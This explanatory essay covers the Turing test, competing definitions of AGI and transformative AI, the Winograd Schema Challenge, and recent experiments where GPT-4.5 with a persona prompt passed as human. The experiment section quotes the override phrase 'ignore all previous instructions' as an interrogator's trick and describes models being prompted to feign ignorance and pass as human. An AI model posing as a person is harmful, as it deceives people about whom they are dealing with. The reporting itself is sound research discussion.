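# Passing as human in conversation and transformative capability as markers of artificial general intelligence

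## Two kinds of evidence for human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match humans across most cognitive work. Nobody can observe such general ability directly, so people judge whether it has arrived, or when it will, by outward signs. For decades the best-known sign was conversation. A machine would have reached human level once people who exchanged typed messages with it could no longer tell it from a person. Other researchers look at the work AI systems can do, for example whether a system can finish a long project alone, carry out scientific research or do a paid job. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass as human in controlled experiments, which raises the question of what success in conversation implies about the abilities that could change or endanger the world.

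### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the conversational test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question of whether machines can think, but set it aside because answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage fixed those definitions, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he found absurd. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to decide which is the woman from their typewritten answers to questions. The man tries to bring about a wrong decision, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's place.

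Turing's criterion is that the machine does as well as a human impostor, and it includes no time limit or fixed percentage. Later in the paper he restated the game with a man in the woman's seat, and researchers today mostly run a plainer version in which a machine and a human both claim to be the human. The name "Turing test" now covers any text conversation in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot do so reliably. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments in which each interrogator questioned two witnesses at once, one human and one machine. The machine passed if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human.

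Two figures often quoted with the test, five minutes and 70%, come from a different passage. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, note that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. The prediction and the criterion set quite different standards, because an interrogator who is right 70% of the time still does better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who announce a pass because a program fooled three judges in ten are using the prediction as the criterion.

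It is unclear how much Turing meant the game to prove. His student Robin Gandy recalled that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with relish, and saw it as propaganda to get the new field taken more seriously. Paul Marks recounts this in Communications of the ACM, in a report on an October 2025 meeting at the Royal Society where speakers argued for retiring the test.

### Definitions of AGI and of transformative AI

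Turing did not use the term AGI, and people who do use it mean different things by it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on an even more commercial definition, under which AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

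*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Its test covers ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from a theory that psychologists derived from a century of human ability tests. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that their definition concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore be AGI by their definition and not by OpenAI's, or the other way round.

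Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI is already here. According to Erika Johnson of the same university, they require breadth across several domains and depth within them, as individual humans have, but not perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike way of working. Only months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 little more than half marks. Progress in those months can hardly explain the whole difference between the two verdicts; most of it comes from the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts, where much apparent disagreement about dates is disagreement about what counts as AGI. One response is to give up the single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*,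 grade systems by performance, range of tasks and autonomy.

Transformative AI is a concept of another sort, because it leaves the comparison with humans out. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which a system or technology can satisfy in any of these ways:

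- It could perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky had practical reasons to define transformative AI by its effects. He was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that chose causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, and for that purpose it could leave aside whether a machine has consciousness or emotions. He also wanted to include systems that surpass humans in only a few domains, since their benefits and risks might differ from those of an all-round intelligence and still deserve attention. His forecast depended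 on this definition too. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many routes to it that do not involve copying most functions of the human brain.

Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how large a change it had in mind, because other people call much smaller things transformative. Some later forecasters use a rate of economic growth instead of the historical comparison. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticizes older phrases such as "human-level AI" and AGI for implying that most concern should go to systems that are humanlike or sufficiently general. Karnofsky's term avoids that implication.

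### What makes one event a marker of another

A marker is an observable event or score that people take as a sign of a capability that is harder to observe. Passing a Turing test might be a marker of AGI or of transformative AI, and any of three relations could support that inference.

A marker is sufficient for a capability if no system could show the marker without having the capability. For example, swimming the English Channel is a sufficient marker of being able to swim a length of a pool. Someone who has never swum the Channel may still be able to swim a length, so a sufficient marker is informative mainly when it appears.

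A marker is necessary if no system could have the capability without showing the marker. For example, interpreting between French and Japanese requires knowing Japanese, though many people who know Japanese could not interpret. A missing necessary marker is informative because it shows that the capability has not arrived. Finding the marker only means that there is one fewer obstacle to the capability.

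A marker may also be neither sufficient nor necessary for the capability and merely tend to arrive before or after it, perhaps because both depend on the same growth in computing power and data. An early marker would still help a forecaster who knew the usual gap, but nobody knows the gap for AGI, which will arrive only once and so offers no earlier cases from which to estimate it. Unlike sufficiency and necessity, which relate two properties of a single system, timing applies to the field as a whole, so the program that passes as human in one year need not be related to the program that transforms chemistry a few years later.

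Real markers are seldom strictly sufficient or necessary, but probability can be used to grade them. Let M be the marker and C the capability. M is sufficient if P(C | M) = 1, and necessary if P(M | C) = 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing M multiplies the odds of C by P(M | C) / P(M | not C). The value of a Turing test as a marker of AGI therefore depends heavily on how often systems that fall short of AGI pass it. Suppose that every AGI would pass a certain test. If half of all lesser systems would also pass, a pass only doubles the odds that a system is an AGI. If one in a hundred would, a pass multiplies the odds by a hundred.

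Turing claimed only that playing the imitation game well was sufficient to show that a machine thinks. He accepted that a thinking machine might fail, because machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could nevertheless play the game well. Later readers, not Turing, added the claim that a machine that passed would go on to change the economy.

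### Four kinds of system

Passing as human and being transformative are separate properties, so a system can have both, either or neither.

| | Not transformative | Transformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes as human** | GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, with instructions to play a young, introverted person who uses slang | Hypothetical: a remote colleague whom nobody can tell from a person and who can do the tasks behind most of the world's wages |
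| **Does not pass as human** | ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | Hypothetical: a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up discovery as much as the Scientific Revolution did, but is no good at small talk |

ELIZA picks out key words in what the user types and returns stock replies. Some users became attached to it, but most interrogators see through it when they can compare it with a real person. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators chose GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a persona, over the real person as the human in 73% of five-minute games. OpenAI had already deprecated the model by the time Jones and Bergen ran a longer follow-up. Although the model passed the test, nothing like an industrial revolution took place before it went out of date.

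GPT-4.5 is in the top left cell, which is for systems that pass but are not transformative, so passing a five-minute test is not sufficient for transformative AI. Slow adoption is a weak objection here, because Karnofsky's detailed definition depends largely on what a system could do, and few people would maintain that GPT-4.5 could have done the work behind half the world's wages. The example does not settle whether any system could pass a much longer test, with expert judges, and still not be transformative.

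Whether passing is necessary for transformative AI depends on the bottom right cell, which holds systems that are transformative but don't pass. The evidence there is thinner because the systems are hypothetical. The research system in the table combines two of Karnofsky's illustrations with an invented weakness at small talk. That weakness might not last, since a system that could do everything a human scientist does might also be able to imitate one if told to. GPT-4.5 moved from the top row to the bottom when its instructions changed. Judges took it for human 73% of the time with a persona prompt and 36% of the time without one. Some systems in the bottom row may be there only because nobody has asked them to pass.

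### The case for conversation and the case against it

Supporters of the test point out that the interrogator is free to choose the questions. Turing thought the question and answer method suitable for introducing "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his sample questions range from a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge to a chess endgame. He compared the test to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The examiner can ask follow-up questions if an answer sounds rehearsed.

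Jones and Bergen apply the same idea to current AI evaluation. Most benchmarks are narrow, fixed sets of questions, and a model may score well because it has memorised material or found a shortcut. An interrogator, by contrast, can change the subject and probe apparent weaknesses. They also read the test more practically, as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. Such a system could take over jobs and social roles that consist largely of conversation, and it could deceive people on a large scale. Neither effect requires the system to understand anything, so for present purposes this argument is stronger than the one about thinking.

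Critics answer that the test measures resemblance to humans. At the Royal Society meeting, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people", according to Communications of the ACM. In terms of Bayes' rule, her claim is that P(M | not C) is high. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the four San Diego scholars, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which reportedly passed through superficial conversational cues and the gullibility of judges. They also draw on psychology to argue that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without, even photographs they have never seen, but it does not follow that they reason as a human sorter would.

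This last argument is stronger against a claim of general intelligence than against a claim of large effects. A machine that reliably did the work of a research institute would have equally large effects even if its process were foreign to human thought. It would matter whether that process failed on unfamiliar problems, and Quattrociocchi and his co-authors argue that current systems do fail on them. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of output for given inputs, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That figure is itself a forecast, not a measurement of what AI has done, so it cannot settle much.

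The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In Johnson's account, the San Diego scholars treat conversation at Turing-test level as only the lowest of three tiers of evidence, below expert problem-solving and revolutionary discovery. Jones and Bergen grant that their results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence. Turing's rules also limit the interrogator. Witnesses may boast of whatever they please, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". He meant demonstrations of beauty and strength, and he did not want a machine's lack of either to count against it. A month of laboratory work does not fit into a typed conversation either, so an interrogator can only ask about it. The dispute is then over whether good enough questions could expose a system that talks well about such work but cannot do it.

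## Does holding a conversation require every other ability? The Winograd schemas

If good questions can expose any machine that talks well about work it cannot do, then a machine that could answer every possible question well would have to be able to do the work. AI researchers made a similar claim when they called natural language "AI-complete", meaning that only a system with general human-level intelligence could master it. Two arguments support the claim, one based on how much a conversation can contain and the other on how much knowledge it takes to understand an ordinary sentence. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a contest in which machines work out what pronouns refer to, tested only the second argument.

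### The origin of the term

Most accounts credit Fanya Montalvo with coining "AI-complete" in the 1980s. AI programs of that period worked only in narrow fields. *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1994), first presented in 1988, described expert systems with 300 to 15,000 rules about one subject. They failed suddenly on tasks outside that subject because they lacked the common sense to recognize its limits. Conversation can turn to any subject, so a program that could talk about anything seemed to need everything the expert systems lacked.

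In his 1992 encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, which he later revised, Shapiro argued that a complete natural-language system would also be a complete intelligent system. His reasons were that people have expressed virtually all human knowledge in language, or could do so, and that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. He also considered vision AI-complete, and he added learning and robotics in the revised article.

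The term imitates "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one takes very long. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

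Many people used "AI-complete" more loosely. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes such a problem as "just too hard". In his 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy tried to make the idea exact. He imagined a "Human Oracle" with the combined abilities of all human minds, and defined an AI problem as any problem that this oracle can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if a computer can convert every other AI problem into it in polynomial time. This definition has the same form as that of NP-completeness. But NP has a mathematical definition, whereas nobody can write down what all human minds together can do, so any proof about AI-completeness is only as exact as our idea of those combined abilities.

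### Turning a written task into a question

Yampolskiy argued that the Turing test is AI-complete. His argument, filled out a little, runs as follows:

1. Take any task that one person can set in writing and another can answer in writing.
2. The interrogator may ask anything, so some possible conversation contains that task.
3. If a human witness can do the task and the machine cannot, the machine's answer in that conversation gives it away.
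4. A machine that no possible conversation would expose can therefore do every such task that the human witness can do.

The conversion is trivial, since the text of the problem becomes the question and that of the solution becomes the expected answer. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) repeats the argument in this short form to show that specifying the limits of human cognition is at least as hard as the test.

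Turing's chess endgame is a good example. In modern notation, the interrogator has only a king, on e1, and the witness has a king on e3 and a rook on h8, with the witness to move. The interrogator can describe all this in two typed sentences. The right answer is to move the rook to h1, which is checkmate, because the rook attacks the whole first row while the witness's king guards the three squares in front of the other king. Only one of the witness's 19 legal moves is mate, so someone who cannot play chess would need luck to find it. An interrogator could also type out a puzzle of coloured squares row by row, with a digit for each colour, or paste in a program that prints the wrong total and ask which line is at fault.

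Yampolskiy notes that chess is not AI-complete, because a position on a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information. Any chess position can be described in a conversation, but few conversations could be encoded as a chess position. Computers could therefore beat world champions at chess without being able to hold a conversation.

Unlike this argument, Shapiro's depends on how the machine produces its answers, because he assumed that nobody could understand language without wide knowledge of the world.

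### A test of common sense in one sentence

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of such knowledge as a replacement for the Turing test, which was well known to be hard to judge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount what followed in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the test, which makes their verdict on it more credible.

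Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on what they know about councils and protests. A council might refuse a permit because it fears violence or because the applicants advocate it.

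A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences containing a pronoun, identical except for a word or two that changes what the pronoun refers to. Levesque added conditions to exclude shortcuts. He ruled out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills cannot be pregnant. He also ruled out a sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in print.

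The test used one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and asked what the pronoun referred to. Because of the pairing, a program that always chose the nearest noun would be right about one sentence of each pair and wrong about the other, so it would score 50% on average, no better than guessing.

The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016. Schemas were slow to write (Davis managed about three an hour), so the organisers used 60 unpaired pronoun problems from existing texts as a preliminary round. The best of the six systems scored 58%, and most of the others did no better than chance. Human volunteers had scored about 90% on similar problems.

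Within three years the results were quite different. Kocijan and colleagues collected the following scores on 273 sentences from the original schemas. BERT, RoBERTa and the GPT systems are language models trained on large amounts of text.

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program that looks up relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model built for the task | 63.7% |
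| 2019 | GPT-2, without further training | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, with further training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with further training on a set called WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without further training | 88.3% |
| 2015 | Human readers, on 143 of the schemas | 92.1% |

Another study put human readers at only 86.5%, though it did not describe its method. RoBERTa was therefore at about human level. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the Winograd schemas and the Turing test both have weaknesses that a system can exploit without the intelligence the tests were meant to detect.

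### Surface cues and WinoGrande

Some of the sentences contained cues that Levesque had meant to exclude. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often repair roofs and seldom repair trees, so a program can pick the roof by word association. Researchers found such cues in 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%. That is too few to explain RoBERTa's 90%, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

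Subtler cues may explain some of the remainder. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and others, who suspected lax scoring, leftover patterns in the sentences and knowledge leaking from the training text. When they changed the task to correct for these, the models' scores fell significantly. But the experiments focused on models trained specially for such problems, and GPT-3 had no such training. Its score is harder to dismiss, although the schemas had been on the web for years and some may have been in its training text.

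WinoGrande was meant to be a larger set that resisted such tricks. Its makers paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences, told them to avoid word associations, and had other workers check the results. To filter the sentences, they used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, then trained many very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. If more than three-quarters of the classifiers resolved a sentence correctly, it probably contained a cue, and the makers could discard it. They repeated this until 12,282 sentences remained.

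Human readers scored 94% on WinoGrande. RoBERTa at first scored 79.1%, but by 2021 another model had reached about 91%. The filter had also damaged the paired design it was supposed to protect, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no partner, so a model biased towards the answer to one sentence would not necessarily get another wrong. They also found that some cues had survived the filter. For example, one sentence could be solved because "anxiety" goes with "nerves". WinoGrande also gave researchers thousands of training sentences, and RoBERTa reached 90% on Levesque's original test after training on them.

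Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in a 2011 email to Davis, saying he expected engineers to find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right. They had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to use it too. Shapiro's argument for the AI-completeness of language makes the same assumption, so machines' success on the schemas weakens his argument too.

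Models' success on Winograd schemas does not refute the argument about what a conversation can contain, because each schema offers only two answers and allows no further questions. Some researchers had wanted entrants to explain their choices, but the creators left explanations out because they saw no clear way to mark them. Later studies found that models often could not pick out the right explanation even when they chose the correct answer. Kocijan and colleagues now suggest longer tasks, free-form answers or interactive questioning, which would bring back much of the difficulty of judging that Levesque had wanted to avoid.

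### What real conversations leave out

The argument from conversation is about a machine that no possible conversation would expose. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took Turing's proposal as a definition of the goal and never considered running it as a practical test. Practical contests came later. They provide much weaker evidence, because an experiment shows only that the machine was not exposed in the conversations it included.

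Interrogators ask only a few of the possible questions. Suppose a machine fails 5% of the questions that a human witness would answer well, and an interrogator picks ten at random. The chance that none of them exposes the machine is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A skilled interrogator would do better by looking for likely weaknesses, so the result depends on the interrogator's skill. Hayes and Ford raised this objection in 1995. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) recounts their point that a pass may mean either that the machine is intelligent or only that nobody asked informative questions. Restricting the topic makes this problem worse. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports that restricted conversation in the Loebner competition, an early series of practical Turing tests, led the most successful entrants to concentrate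 on faking human fallibility. The questions that interrogators choose in modern experiments are therefore important evidence.

Many tasks take too long to use in a conversation test. Yampolskiy's proof requires that a computer can quickly turn a problem into a question, which is easy, but it doesn't limit how long the answer takes. "Find the fault in this program" is a short message even if the program has 100,000 lines and a good engineer would need a week to answer. Neither witness could do this in a five-minute test, so the interrogator would learn nothing by asking. Tests that last for hours allow harder questions, but still not ones that take a week.

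The machine is judged against the human foil, the person it competes with. Yampolskiy's oracle can prove theorems and diagnose rare diseases because it combines the best of every human mind, but a real foil is one person, who probably can do neither. If both witnesses say that they know nothing about organic chemistry, the machine's ignorance does not count against it. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and claims never to have been able to write poetry. A human could easily say the same, so the answer does not show whether the witness could write one. Even to pass in every possible conversation, a machine would only have to match its foil, so passing against ordinary foils could not establish that it can do expert research. Expert foils would raise the standard, but only in their own fields.

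Finally, a typed conversation cannot test some abilities. A witness can explain how to thread a needle without being able to thread one, so physical tasks need their own tests. Vision is a less obvious example, because an interrogator who describes a photograph in words has already recognized what it shows. Yampolskiy avoids this problem by letting a computer display a string of data to his oracle as a picture, but a witness in a typed conversation has no such help.

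### Wider abilities did follow

Defenders of the old view can reply that, despite the flaws in the argument, language models did gain much of the wider ability. Yampolskiy listed machine translation as probably AI-complete. He also wrote in 2012 that no program could turn an ordinary-language description into working code outside strictly restricted domains. Language models now do both. Kocijan and colleagues doubted that language models had reliable common sense, but their evidence came from systems such as GPT-3 and is a poor guide to current models.

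This reply better supports the claim that high scores on the schemas were an early sign of general ability than the claim that they were sufficient for it. In 2019, RoBERTa could resolve pronouns about as well as people could, but it was built to fill gaps in text and could not hold a conversation or write a program on request. Its score therefore did not prove that it had common sense or general ability. Larger models trained on more text went on to acquire many other skills, so the score was a better guide to where language models were heading than to what RoBERTa could do.

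## What people tested when language models passed the Turing test

Jones and Bergen classified what interrogators asked in the experiments in which GPT-4.5 passed. They also ran the same models with two different sets of instructions, which suggests how much of the score came from something other than the models' abilities.

### Two witnesses on a split screen

Many earlier experiments used a two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. In one such test, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, but real people only 67% of the time. Interrogators in a two-party test can distort the score by suspecting everyone or no one. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that exactly one of their two witnesses was human and could compare the answers directly.

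The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and, in a repeat of the experiment, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight games, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a human witness and a machine on a split screen that resembled a messaging app. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not give it away. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games after exclusions.

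Jones and Bergen had registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a definition of success after seeing the results. Their main hypothesis was that interrogators would do no better than chance, but bored interrogators clicking at random would produce the same result. They therefore included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of games, so most of them were paying enough attention to recognize a crude program.

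The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators judged the machine to be the human. LLaMa-3.1-405B is a language model from Meta, and GPT-4o is an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
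| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses significantly more often than chance in both groups. LLaMa did so only on Prolific, and its score among undergraduates was not significantly different from 50%. Without the persona prompt, both models scored significantly below 50% among undergraduates, though not on Prolific, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

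### Thirty-seven points from a change of instructions

Both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Both also supplied background that a human participant would have, such as recent news. The persona prompt added the slangy, introverted young person. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*, this character spells badly, types mostly in lower case, is bad at maths, knows little and would "never use a full sentence when a word or two will do".

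The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen assigned witnesses at random, so a difference between interrogators is unlikely to explain the gap, and the underlying model was the same. The prompt did not enable GPT-4.5 to prove harder theorems or write better programs, and it probably led the model to display less of what it could do. The score therefore cannot be a measure of the model's abilities alone. The choice of model mattered less than the prompt. GPT-4.5 was 17 points ahead of LLaMa with the persona prompt, and the two were almost level without it.

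Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt doesn't undermine the pass. Every AI system needs some instruction or programming, and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a good answer to doubts that GPT-4.5 can imitate a person, but it doesn't make the score a marker of wider abilities, because GPT-4.5 had the same abilities when it failed without the prompt.

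Jones and Bergen think the failure without a persona is informative. The model had been told to seem human, but in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models may lack the ability "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". He and Jones did part of that work for GPT-4.5 when they chose their persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

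Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with a newer model, GPT-5.2. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest its own prompt. It wrote a character sketch of a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who aimed to be credible as an ordinary person, not to seem intelligent or helpful. The sketch allowed for hesitation, forgetfulness and evasive answers. Segersven and Henttonen used it, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

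They had registered a prediction that Finnish judges would beat chance, because models train on much less Finnish than English and because written Finnish differs markedly from spoken Finnish. In 36 games without a time limit, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 judges were undecided. The prediction failed, but with so few games, the result is also compatible, by a rough calculation, with judges who would be right two times in three in the long run. The experiment did not include a weak program like ELIZA to show how attentive the judges were, and matching the length of answers removed one possible clue.

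### Small talk and the value of ignorance

The five-minute conversations in Jones and Bergen's study had a median length of about eight messages, or roughly four questions and four replies. The machine imagined earlier, which fails 5% of questions, would have an 81% chance of answering four random questions without being exposed, compared with 60% for ten.

The questions were seldom difficult. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human, and in 13% they tested its awareness of its surroundings, such as the weather. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. A game could fall into more than one category. If the 12% share held for GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, the model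 faced knowledge or reasoning questions in about 30 of its 254 games. The experiment therefore provided very little evidence of whether the model could do research or hold down a skilled job.

The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Few people did either, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics improved accuracy or better interrogators happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can describe both. Undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than Prolific participants, and they could ask fellow students about places to eat on campus. But the undergraduates were more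 accurate with nearly every strategy, so their choice of questions does not fully explain their advantage.

When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on what a witness didn't know. One interrogator wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Broad knowledge would be valuable in a machine that did scientific research, but a witness who displayed it in this game risked being judged a machine. The persona prompt helped GPT-4.5 avoid that risk. Feigned mistakes are a problem for the Turing test generally.

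### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Five minutes may be too short to judge whether someone is human, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment in which every game lasted 15 minutes. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant.

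GPT-5's 59% is hard to compare with GPT-4.5's 73%, because GPT-5's games were three times as long and the 73% includes undergraduates. Among Prolific participants alone, GPT-4.5 scored 76% and GPT-5 scored 59%, a gap of 16 points before rounding. LLaMa played in both experiments with the same persona, and its score among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%, or 9 points. If the longer format lowered GPT-5's score as much, about 7 points remain, which could easily be chance in samples of about 150 games each. Jones and Bergen had also picked the persona prompt because it worked well with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, and another might have suited GPT-5 better. Treating the two scores as a trend would suggest that OpenAI's models were getting worse at a time when their time horizons (the length of task they can finish alone) were growing.

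Extra time may help interrogators a little. They caught ELIZA more often in the 15-minute games than in the five-minute ones, and in the five-minute experiments they were more accurate against LLaMa in games that lasted longer. But within the 15-minute experiment, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticizes Jones and Bergen's format and proposes a stricter one, with a quiz beforehand and bonus payments. It cites two experiments with results very different from theirs. Temtsin and others set no time limit, and their interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of cases. Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in 9 of 10 WhatsApp conversations, which lasted only about seven minutes, so a short test does not guarantee a pass. Both experiments used models older than GPT-4.5, so it is hard to tell how much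 the format contributed to the difference. Jones and Bergen agree that paid incentives, practice with feedback, expert interrogators and tests lasting hours might change the outcome.

### Gullible judges and misread clues

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities. Critics of the Turing test often cite this effect as evidence that people are too easily fooled. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* calls this criticism unfair to Turing and traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and later reinterpreted the test.

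Jones and Bergen's results partly support the critics, since interrogators took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games, about as often as GPT-4o. But some chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI would be so rude. By 2025 people firmly expected chatbots to be helpful and polite, and ELIZA did not fit that expectation. These interrogators were comparing ELIZA with their idea of an AI, not mistaking a simple program for an intelligent one.

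A related objection is that GPT-4.5 won through superficial tricks such as slang and missing punctuation. Jones and Bergen concede that interrogators focused heavily on style. But they reply that in a three-party game, the machine must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They argue that superficial tricks alone could not achieve this, even though a model might fail for superficial reasons.

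The reply counters the idea that interrogators would accept any plausible chatter, but it is less convincing about style. If interrogators believe that slang is a sign of a human, a machine will win by using more slang than the person it is compared with. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. The Finnish experiment gives direct evidence that such a belief can mislead judges. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges, and Segersven and Henttonen found that only 2 of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In most cases the model had written the colloquial answer.

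GPT-4.5's score of 73% also implies that it was not strictly indistinguishable from the human witnesses. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so the messages must have contained clues that the interrogators misread.

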